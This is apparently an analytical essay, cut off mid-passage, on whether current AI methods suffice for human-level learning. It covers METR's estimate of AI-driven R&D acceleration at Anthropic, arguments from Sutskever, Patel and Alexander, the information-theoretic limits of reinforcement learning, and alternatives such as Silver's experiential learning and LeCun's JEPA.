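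In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that coding models were making Anthropic's work only 15 to 20% faster overall, up from perhaps 5% six months before. In the autumn Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examine its internal data for 11 weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this number had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

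METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively estimates AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the old pace was 1, the current pace is 1.9, and AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. On this simple reading, Anthropic would now be moving at about 1.18 without AI, so AI makes its progress roughly 1.6 times as fast.

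In informal Slack polls, staff who used the most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, estimating that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't make a whole company equally faster. Amodei invokes Amdahl's law, which describes how the slow parts of a process limit the total gain. If AI made 41% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, all the work would take 0.59 + 0.41/12, or about 0.62, of the original time, a speed-up of 1.6 times.

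The acceleration may be smaller than it looks. Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Infobae adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look fast. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The case for a continuing acceleration also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz notes that anyone looking only at released models could argue that there was a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace.

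The argument also depends on evidence the public can't see. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, though METR says much of this material had several plausible interpretations. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

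Patel reminded Amodei of an older reason for caution about people's reports of their own productivity. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them faster on projects they knew well, but the tools had slowed them down by about 20%. Amodei replied that Anthropic is under too much commercial pressure to fool itself. The tools have improved a great deal since that trial, and METR's estimate of 1.9 uses benchmark scores instead of impressions, so the trial casts far more doubt on the Slack polls than on METR's estimate.

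Anthropic takes the acceleration seriously in the filings for its planned public share sale. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the original prospectus as saying that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. By his account, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. In an amended version, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic warns that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. That definition comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which governs how the company handles dangerous capabilities.

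Anthropic also says in the filing that it hasn't found any current model to be over the threshold and that it did not always notice past accelerations at once, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. A prospectus is odd evidence, because lawyers include every risk they can think of and investors may well see this particular risk as good news. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* counts more than 90 pages of risks. Outside reviewers went further than the company did. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July.

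OpenAI's Pachocki attributes less to automation. He writes in a footnote that AI accounts for only "a smaller part" of the steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026, although it has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's 80%, which concerns benchmark scores at Anthropic.

Premise 4 depends on how quickly AI helps researchers find new ideas about learning, and none of these figures measures that. Benchmark scores can rise because a company fixes its software, cleans its data and runs more experiments. McCandlish summarises METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If people would have taken ten years to find a missing idea, and AI speeds up that search by the same 1.6 times that it seems to speed up everything else, the wait would fall to a little over six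 years. It would fall further if the speed-up grew, but might barely change if the speed-up were confined to programming.

Pachocki expects more because of what happened in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and results came in quick succession once it switched to the model with a loss of 0.76. He thinks a similar rapid series of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, because deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years.

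He concedes that deep learning relies more on experiments, but the difference is bigger than he allows. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic later cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Whether or not that claim holds up, a Lean proof can be checked without experiments, while a proposed learning algorithm has to be tested in a large network, on varied tasks, over a long period. Many methods that look good in small models fail in big ones, so an AI that proposed a thousand algorithms a day would still have to wait for the compute to try them.

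AI may be able to contribute more than programming. Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at MIT, and his collaborators reported in November that GPT-6 Astra could tell from another network's weights that the network had learned to play the video game Pong. Astra also repaired a known fault in a small language model, which raised the model's score on a mathematics test sixfold, and wrote the weights of a Go-playing network by hand. These networks are thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to Hindustan Times. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, thinks Astra could probably do this only because its training included earlier experiments by people. If so, the result shows that AI can apply known ideas very skilfully, which would help to develop an extension that someone had already thought of, but it is weaker evidence about whether AI would come up with a new principle.

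### How long a new paradigm might take

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that language models will never be enough. He disputes the conclusion sceptics often draw from this, that artificial general intelligence must be far away. He says that depends on how big the missing paradigm is. His landmarks on the way to current models are neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer and the language model in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. Yann LeCun thinks the field went wrong in 2017 but would keep deep learning. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, would combine deep learning with something else.

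Alexander then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb which says that something that has lasted a certain time should be expected to last about as long again. His numbers fit a simple model. Suppose that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between the last paradigm and the next one of the same size. If A years of the gap have passed, the chance that more than x years remain is

A / (A + x)

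Setting this to one half gives x = A. Setting it to three quarters gives x = A/3, so there is a 25% chance that the wait will be shorter than A/3. Alexander gives the 25% and 50% figures for the transformer and for deep learning, and the other figures in the table follow from the same formula.

| Size of the missing advance | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
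|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer and language model (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander emphasises the 25% chance of a new paradigm within three to five years, about as soon as people who believe in language models expect general intelligence anyway. The formula also gives a 25% chance that it will take longer than 27 or 48 years. Both estimates follow from having almost no information. Someone who applied the rule in 1970, three years after the multi-layer perceptron, would have expected deep learning by 1973. Someone who applied it in 2009, a year before deep learning arrived by Alexander's dating, would have expected it by 2051.

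The answers also depend heavily on which landmarks one counts. Alexander's list leaves out backpropagation, the method of computing weight changes that researchers popularised in 1986 and that every later model on the list uses. If the missing idea is as big as backpropagation, A is 40 and the 25% point moves to 13 years. The formula also estimates only when the next big advance will come, and that advance may not be the one human-level learning needs. If two independent advances were necessary, each with a 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of getting both in that time would be one in sixteen.

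To the objection that the easy discoveries have already been made, Alexander replies that fields attract more researchers as they mature, which tends to keep the time between advances about constant. He adds that AI has grown unusually fast and will soon have AIs doing research too, so he thinks the wait will be no longer than he estimates. The gaps on his list shrink from 43 years to 7, 5 and 2. But the recent entries are smaller advances than the early ones, and any list written today would probably divide the last ten years more finely than the 1970s.

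He also expects a new paradigm to take effect quickly, because companies spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT building up compute, which they now have. That is a fair point about chips and data centres, but a different way of learning might still need different software and a different kind of data. If it learned from long experience, researchers would have to wait for that experience or simulate it. Adding reinforcement learning for reasoning was a smaller change, and it took about two years after GPT-4.

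Alexander's final claim is that companies won't risk new paradigms while scaling works, and that if scaling stops working, they'll try the proposals they already have "lying around" and resume progress at the same rate after a few months. This assumes that someone will have developed a suitable proposal by then. Yet the same companies control most of the compute and employ many of the researchers his argument for rapid discovery relies on. If they avoid new paradigms until scaling fails, smaller groups that can't test their ideas at full scale will do most of the searching, and the delay could be much longer than a few months.

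## The argument that current models generalise too poorly

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, is one of the smaller groups looking for a different method, and he explained why in his November 2025 interview. His argument was informal, but it has five steps. Models score very well on hard tests but fail at simple tasks of a similar kind. People generalise far better, even in fields as new as coding. People must therefore learn by some better principle. More scale won't produce that principle. So companies will keep improving their models with current methods for a while, before those methods "peter out" short of human-level learning.

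Sutskever described a simple failure to Patel. A user asks a coding model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the user points this out, the model agrees but brings back the first bug, and the user can go back and forth between the two. Sutskever has two possible explanations for how a model with excellent test scores can do this. The first, which he calls more whimsical, is that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded to notice basic things. The second is that companies design training exercises with the benchmarks in mind, and the models generalise too poorly for this training to help much with anything else.

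Sutskever expects someone to build a system that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, in 5 to 20 years, or between late 2030 and late 2045. He gave no calculation for this range.

### Two students with the same score

Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, in which contestants solve algorithm puzzles under time limits. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every problem available and memorises all the techniques. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever said models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because companies collect every contest problem ever written, generate variations and train models on them all.

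The analogy explains why a contest score can be a poor guide to other work, but it doesn't show that long practice does any harm. Most people would bet on the second student because reaching the same level in a hundredth of the time suggests talent. A student with that talent who also practised for 10,000 hours would presumably beat both.

Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever replied that such students have the "it" factor, and that he had known one as an undergraduate. This gives the difference a name but doesn't explain it. Patel also wondered whether pretraining generalises any better than reinforcement learning, or just covers so much that it amounts to practice at everything. Sutskever said this was very hard to reason about, because nobody can easily tell how a model relies on its pretraining data. If so, it is also hard to measure how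 badly models generalise, because a correct answer could come from understanding or from something similar in the data.

The companies are in effect betting that they can give models the first student's 10,000 hours of practice in every subject. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay from June 2026, describes the plan as training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of simulated environments until general problem-solving skills emerge. This practice is very inefficient, but a company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of conversations.

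### What Sutskever expected in 2023

In 2023, when Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, he was much more hopeful about the method. He told Patel it would go "really, really far" and disputed the idea that a model trained to predict human text could never surpass humans. He argued that a model has to work out the thoughts and feelings behind what people write in order to predict it. One could then ask the model what a person with far greater insight would do, even if no such person exists. To answer, the model would have to generalise beyond every example in its data. Two years later, he thought models generalised "dramatically worse than people".

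Sutskever's views changed less than these quotations suggest. Even in 2023 he thought it quite likely that the final form of artificial general intelligence would differ somewhat from existing models and would probably combine older ideas. He also predicted that dedicated training would make models much better at multi-step reasoning, which happened with o1 a year later. He thought a disappointing economic impact by 2030 was unlikely, but when Patel asked what would explain one, he chose unreliability. By 2025 unreliable generalisation had become his main concern, and he no longer believed that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

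He cited no experiment that had changed his mind. His commercial interests had changed. In 2023 he worked for the company selling the current approach, and in 2025 he ran one that had raised $3 billion to try something else. That is a reason to check his arguments from both years carefully, but it isn't evidence against them.

### Why a grade at the end teaches slowly

Suppose a model spends 10,000 steps on a proof and fails. At step 2,000 it chose a substitution that couldn't work, and by step 3,000 its own reasoning had shown this. If training uses only a single grade at the end, it makes all 10,000 steps less probable, including the good ones. A value function estimates the chance of success during the attempt. Its estimate might fall from 0.5 to 0.1 at step 3,000, and the training program could then penalise the substitution without penalising the sound work before it or running the last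 7,000 steps.

Patel objected that DeepSeek, when developing its reasoning model R1, had found it difficult to estimate the value of a partly finished chain of reasoning. The chain can go in many directions, and a model often has a wrong idea, turns back and still succeeds. Sutskever called this objection a lack of faith in deep learning and said he fully expected value functions to come into use.

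Sutskever himself says, though, that a value function only makes learning faster, so it can't be the missing principle. This concession may be too generous to current methods, because a slow learner needs more experience and some work offers very little. An agent that closes a family firm's accounts gets only four attempts a year, so it can't make up for slow learning with more practice. A value function also has to judge unfamiliar situations, so it needs to generalise well itself. Sutskever says that a teenage driver's sense of how the drive is going is extremely robust, but a model's value function might not be.

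Apart from arriving late, a grade contains little information. Patel worked out how little in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes with probability p, a pass/fail result carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. At a pass rate of 1%, a pass is a surprise worth 6.64 bits, but it happens only once in a hundred attempts. A failure is worth 0.014 bits, because it was almost certain. The average is about 0.08 bits. At a pass rate of 50% it is 1 bit, the maximum.

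In pretraining, the model receives the correct token instead of a grade. The token provides −log₂ p bits of information, where p is the probability the model had given it. The table compares the information from a grade with the information from the correct token when the answer is one token long. The first row is for an untrained model guessing from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| Chance of the right answer | Pass/fail result, at most | Seeing the right answer |
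|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 bits | 16.6 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.15 bits |

The same limit applies to Group Relative Policy Optimisation. If a model makes eight attempts at a problem it solves 1% of the time, all eight fail in 92% of cases, and the rewards then don't change the weights. At a 50% pass rate, all eight get the same result less than 1% of the time. Developers can therefore make each attempt more informative by raising the difficulty as the model improves. Self-play has the same advantage, since an opponent of equal strength keeps the win rate near 50%.

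Reinforcement learning compares much worse with pretraining when attempts are long. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model can gain up to 16 bits per token early in pretraining and about 3 bits per token for most of it. A pass/fail grade on a 100,000-token attempt yields at most 1 bit in total. Pretraining therefore supplies at least 300,000 times as much information per token, or nearly 4 million times as much if only 1% of attempts pass.

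Reinforcement learning has nevertheless worked very well. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that this success can be reconciled with the reasoning above. Its writer had at first accepted that reasoning and found the success mysterious. Patel's own answer is that the bits differ in value. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is how internet text tends to continue, while a grade shows directly whether the model did a useful task. A few bits can also be enough if the model only has to choose among things it can already do. Twenty bits can pick one strategy out of a million, but they are far too few to teach a complicated strategy from nothing.

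The bound applies only to a pass/fail result. Patel points out that an entrepreneur whose company fails learns far more from what she saw along the way than from the failure itself. Developers can give models richer feedback too, such as the error messages used in some forms of self-distillation. The inefficiency is therefore a weakness of one kind of reward, and developers could overcome it without abandoning the current approach.

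### Whether practice on one task helps with another

The weakest part of Sutskever's argument may be the claim that training on one task does little for others, because published experiments have produced conflicting results. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24, then changed what the picture cards were worth. Reinforcement learning improved the model's play under the new rule, while training it to imitate solutions made its play worse.

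In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 open models trained for reasoning and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had improved little in other areas. They then trained versions of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. The versions trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, whereas those trained by imitation often lost general abilities. The training method therefore seems to explain some of the poor transfer in the models they first examined.

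*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), by Cheng, Hao and colleagues, provides the most informative result for this dispute. They trained models on six kinds of problem. Models readily improved at mathematics, code and science when trained on other kinds, but improved substantially at logic puzzles, simulations and tables only when trained on those. Pretraining covers the first three heavily and the other three much less. This fits Sutskever's suspicion that a model's reliability depends on what its pretraining data happens to support.

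Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or just makes existing ones easier to use. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts. In contrast, *ProRL* (2025) reports that a small model trained for much longer on more varied tasks solved some problems that the original never solved in any number of attempts.

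These studies contradict the claim that practice never carries over, and they support the weaker claim that it carries over best to subjects the model already learned in pretraining. But the controlled experiments used fairly small models and far fewer environments than the companies use, and all of them measured scores rather than how fast a model learns a new kind of work.

The evidence from 2026 about leading models is less systematic. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel asks why models have improved much more slowly at operating ordinary websites than at coding, although a program can easily check whether an order went through. He answers that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same coding exercise in identical simulated machines, but Amazon would block a thousand bots that tried the same checkout. This would matter less if skill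 at coding carried over well to websites. Patel acknowledges other causes, including a lack of pretraining data with images and the large amount of context that video takes up.

He also expects models to become good at using websites once they can build accurate copies to practise on. A court case or an election is harder to copy. The result may take months, and nobody can rerun the events repeatedly to find out which decision made the difference. The companies need skills from replayable tasks to carry over to this kind of work, and Patel calls it an open empirical question whether they will.

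Amodei told Patel that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when it is used on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that models' skills won't generalise well. If skill doesn't carry over from short tasks to long ones, he asks, how would it carry over from office exercises to building a business? He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark. Amodei was explaining a technical fault in handling long inputs, which is different from the ability to plan.

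Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* is more pessimistic. It says companies have put a lot of effort into making reinforcement learning generalise beyond easily checked tasks, without it "hugely paying off" so far. It also says that even within software engineering, models show worse judgement than an intern in many areas. This is opinion rather than measurement, but it describes the same unevenness that Sutskever complained about a year earlier, when models were much weaker.

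Patel's information essay gives a reason why such unevenness might last. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that a coding model solves problems in two ways. Usually it matches the problem to a familiar pattern, which works 60% of the time. Once in a thousand attempts it reasons about the whole program, which works 90% of the time. The better approach has less than a 1% chance of appearing in a group of eight attempts, so training keeps reinforcing the pattern-matching, and the better approach may become rarer still. Longer tasks might favour the better approach by making pattern-matching fail, but Patel doubts that this will be enough.

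### Whether scale would close the gap

Supporters of the current approach reply that models will become less uneven as they grow. Natural language processing once had many problems that were thought to be fundamental, and larger models solved most of them. Patel grants that with more reinforcement learning, models have become smarter and quicker to learn within a session. Developers can also fix weak spots one at a time.

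Larger networks need less data to reach the same loss, but in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues from the scaling laws that no increase in size would be enough to match human sample efficiency. He estimates that frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters and the brain has 100 trillion synapses. If a synapse is comparable to a parameter, models would need to grow twentyfold to match the brain's size, and by his argument they would still need more data than people do.

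In the loss formula, the 2022 study of compute-optimal training fitted exponents of about 0.34 for the parameter penalty and 0.28 for the data penalty. When a company divides its compute in the best way, 0.34 times the parameter penalty equals 0.28 times the data penalty, which makes the parameter penalty 0.82 times as large as the data penalty. An infinitely large network would have no parameter penalty, so the data penalty could grow to 1.82 times its old size without raising the loss. The amount of data could then fall by a factor of

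1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten. By his count, a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, and frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He thinks people remain thousands of times more efficient even counting everything they see and hear. So if the formula holds, parameters alone can't close the gap. However, the formula describes only one way of training and doesn't rule out a better algorithm. It also concerns learning during pretraining, whereas the companies care more about how quickly a finished model learns in context.

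Evolution might explain some of the advantage humans have over models in childhood, but Patel thinks models still learn less efficiently than people after pretraining. Companies hire hundreds of experts for each skill they want a model to have, and the model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at every exercise, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. This evidence is suggestive, but companies buy as much practice as they find profitable, which may be far more than a model needs.

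Sutskever allows that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think. If they do, people might owe their efficiency to sheer computing power rather than to a missing principle. In a comment on Patel's 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Ryan Greenblatt put the brain's computation over a lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon. A model trained at that scale would use over 3,000 times as much computation in total, but spread it over far more data. If the person learns from 200 million tokens and the model from 100 trillion, the person uses about 150 times as much computation per token.

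That comparison is very rough, and much of the brain's work goes into seeing and moving. But it suggests that developers might be able to use more computation to make up for having less data, if they knew how to get more learning out of each example. Making the network larger is one way, but under the formula it can reduce the data needed by a factor of 8.5 at most. A better way would probably count as a new idea, which would favour the extension view over the sufficiency view.

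The prediction that current methods will stall has little direct support so far. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* cites an estimate by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more compute to produce a gain like that between two GPT generations. Ord based this on a few published charts. Since then, OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen steeply and METR has measured faster progress at Anthropic, so any slowdown in one kind of training has not yet slowed overall progress. Transformer found "little hard evidence" in 2026 that scaling would stop working soon. Sutskever told Patel that the models would continue to improve without becoming "it", so steady progress doesn't refute him. Whether the prediction is right depends largely on what would count as stalling.

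### An employee nobody can coach

Patel reached a similar conclusion from trying to use models at work. His argument would still apply if models generalised well, because even a gifted employee who never got better at the job would eventually disappoint.

By June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools to help produce his podcast. He reported in a Dwarkesh Podcast essay that models scored about five out of ten at rewriting transcripts, choosing clips and helping to draft essays. His human editors weren't perfect at first either, but they noticed what he and the audience liked and improved over months. If he rejected a model's first four paragraphs and showed it his own versions, it began to make good suggestions, but it lost what it had learned about his taste when the session ended.

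Patel compares guiding a model with written instructions to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom makes one attempt and leaves at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. However good the notes become, no student learns to play. Session summaries can fail in a similar way. Patel found that Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

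Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel responds that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for each small part of their job. Laboratories prepare their slides differently, and the small tasks change from day to day.

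Greenblatt replied that people probably learn on the job much as reinforcement learning works, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each adjustment, but he considers these differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He also thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast problems, if a company packaged it as an easy feature. He is probably right about a task as regular as choosing clips. For work that changes from day to day, a model would have to learn from a handful of examples, and closing a gap as large as a thousandfold may require a different method, even if the difference is one of degree.

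Patel softened parts of his argument in 2026 but still holds it. He now accepts that companies can train models for common office tasks in advance, and that doing so is enormously valuable, even if inefficient. In 2025 he had predicted that if progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, largely because models couldn't build up context. His rating of models at choosing clips has also risen, and in February he told Amodei it was seven out of ten. But after that interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* still called him "remarkably obsessed" with continual learning.

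In his June 2026 essay, he takes longer contexts more seriously as an alternative, but argues that learning must eventually go back into the weights, because stored context would keep growing with every user and because he thinks compressing experience helps people to generalise. Companies use 30 to 50% of their compute to run models for customers, which he considers wasteful because he says it does almost nothing to improve the models. That is somewhat overstated, since companies can use a released model's failures to train the next one.

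In his 2025 essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. In December he thought companies would release a first version of continual learning in 2026 and might need another 5 to 10 years to reach the human level. The lower half of Sutskever's range is close to Patel's forecast. But Patel expects gradual improvements that rival companies quickly copy, while Sutskever thinks much will depend on understanding generalisation.

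### The principle Sutskever won't describe

When Patel asked how a machine might learn as people do, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them. He takes the human example as proof that it can be done. The example proves that brains can do it, but not that a compact principle explains how or that engineers can reproduce it within 20 years. He has given outsiders no way to test those further claims.

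Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reported in July that Safe Superintelligence had released no product and given no public demonstration in two years. Nvidia invested that month after getting what its announcement called rare access to the company's research. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* reports that Sutskever said the work focuses on overlooked aspects of how the human brain works. It also reports that the deal should give the company ten times as much computing power within a year.

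Nvidia's decision is some evidence that informed people found the research promising. The evidence is limited because Nvidia sells the chips the company will use, and investors often back ideas they think will probably fail. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a product might be close. A public model would let outsiders compare how quickly it and its rivals learn unfamiliar work, even if Sutskever kept the method secret.

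## The alternative approaches being tried

Safe Superintelligence is one of the "neolabs", research companies founded by researchers who left large AI companies. Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that The Economist counted 29 neolabs founded in two years, which had raised a total of $23 billion. Fewer than 35% (at most ten) had released a commercial product, and slightly more than half had published code, often for a research demonstration.

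Not all of these companies want to replace the current approach. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion and offers a service for fine-tuning existing models. The money is unevenly spread. If The Economist's total includes the $8 billion it attributes to Safe Superintelligence, that company has about a third of the total, and the other 28 have raised an average of just over $500 million each.

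### Learning from one's own actions

Richard Sutton and David Silver think language models lack experience of their own. A model is trained on what people wrote after they had acted, rather than learning by acting and seeing what happens. Silver studied under Sutton and led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he compares human data to a fossil fuel. He says it has provided an amazing shortcut, but a system that learns for itself could keep learning without limit. He expects attempts to reach superintelligence through language models to fail.

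Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, was founded in November 2025, according to Fortune (2026). It raised over $1 billion the following April and was worth $5 billion by September, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin of Sequoia, one of its investors, describe the company's goal as a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own actions, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, without pretraining or imitating people.

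The best-known algorithm for learning this way is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto described mathematically in the 1980s. The agent has a value function, V, and corrects its estimates after every step:

V(now) ← V(now) + α [r + γV(next) − V(now)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, α sets the size of the correction, and γ, which is at most 1, reduces the value of later rewards. Suppose a robot looking for its charger estimates its chance of success at 0.5 in the hallway and 0.9 in the kitchen doorway. It moves from the hallway to the doorway without receiving a reward. With α at 0.1 and γ at 1, its estimate for the hallway rises to 0.54. The robot has learned before finding the charger, and nobody had to grade the attempt. Researchers later found that the brain's dopamine system uses the same algorithm, as Transformer notes. That is a good reason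 to think the algorithm matters for animal learning, but human learning may require much more.

### Why AlphaZero worked

Silver's strongest evidence is AlphaZero, the 2017 program that learned chess from the rules alone. Its network looks at a position and produces a probability for each legal move and a prediction of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before moving, the program uses these outputs to explore several hundred continuations, concentrating on the promising ones. This search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The program plays both sides until the game ends, then adjusts the network to reduce

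(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

for each position. The first term compares the predicted result v with the actual result z. The second compares the network's probability p(a) for each move with π(a), the share of the search that went to that move. If the network gave a knight sacrifice 5% but the search spent 60% of its effort there, training raises the network's probability for the sacrifice. The next search then starts from better guesses and finds still better moves.

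Chess suits this approach unusually well because the program can simulate any move exactly, every game ends with an indisputable result, and playing millions of games takes few resources. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the program grandmasters train against.

AlphaZero showed that a system can learn without human examples, but it needed far more practice than a person does. DeepMind reported 44 million games of self-play for chess, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. The algorithm was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so no network used what it had learned at chess to learn Go faster. Transformer suggests that a learning strategy might carry over between fields even when particular chess tricks don't. Ineffable would have to demonstrate this for its method to count as human-level learning.

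### Finding a reward outside games

Most work has no clear measure of success like checkmate in chess. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton propose building rewards from things an agent can measure, with the user's feedback determining which measurements count. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps. If the user complained of exhaustion, the system would change the combination. This gives the agent frequent signals without a person grading every action. But it works less well for a bookkeeper, because a firm's profit depends on many things the bookkeeper doesn't control, and good judgement about a suspicious invoice may never show up in any measurement.

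An agent without human data also has trouble getting started. Random moves eventually finish a game of chess, so AlphaZero had results to learn from at the start. An agent pressing 50 keys at random would type a particular 20-character command about once in 10³⁴ attempts. Language models avoid this problem because of their pretraining. Huang and Lin say that Ineffable's agent will learn in "a world built to teach it", which could start with easy tasks. People would then supply knowledge through the design of that world instead of through text.

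Sutton has proposed a more ambitious design called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". The agent would pick out features of its experience that seem important and set itself the task of bringing them about, which would give it useful goals long before any outside reward arrived. For each feature it would learn an option, a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking until it reaches a door. It would then learn what each option leads to and plan with whole options instead of single movements. When Sutton presented the design in 2025, he acknowledged that it relied on deep networks that could keep learning reliably, and that these did not yet exist.

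Ineffable has no product, and Transformer doesn't expect it to have one for quite some time. A convincing success would be a single agent that mastered one unfamiliar environment after another and needed less practice each time. To do most office jobs, the agent would also have to learn human language. If it learned by reading billions of documents, it would start to resemble the models Silver left DeepMind to get away from.

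### Predicting a summary instead of every pixel

Yann LeCun thinks current AI systems lack a good model of how the world works, which would let them predict the results of an action before taking it. He doesn't object to learning from huge amounts of recorded data, but he disagrees about what a network should learn to predict.

In a video of a car passing a tree on a windy day, the car's path is predictable, but the movement of each leaf is not. If a pixel among the leaves is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), a system penalised for the square of its error does best by predicting grey (0.5), and its average penalty stays at 0.25 however long it trains. A video contains a vast number of such pixels, so much of the training goes into details that can't be predicted and don't matter.

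LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, predicts an abstract representation instead. An encoder, E, turns the visible part of the video, x, into a list of numbers. A second encoder, E′, does the same for the hidden part, y. A third network, the predictor P, tries to get from the first list to the second, and training reduces the distance between its prediction and the real one:

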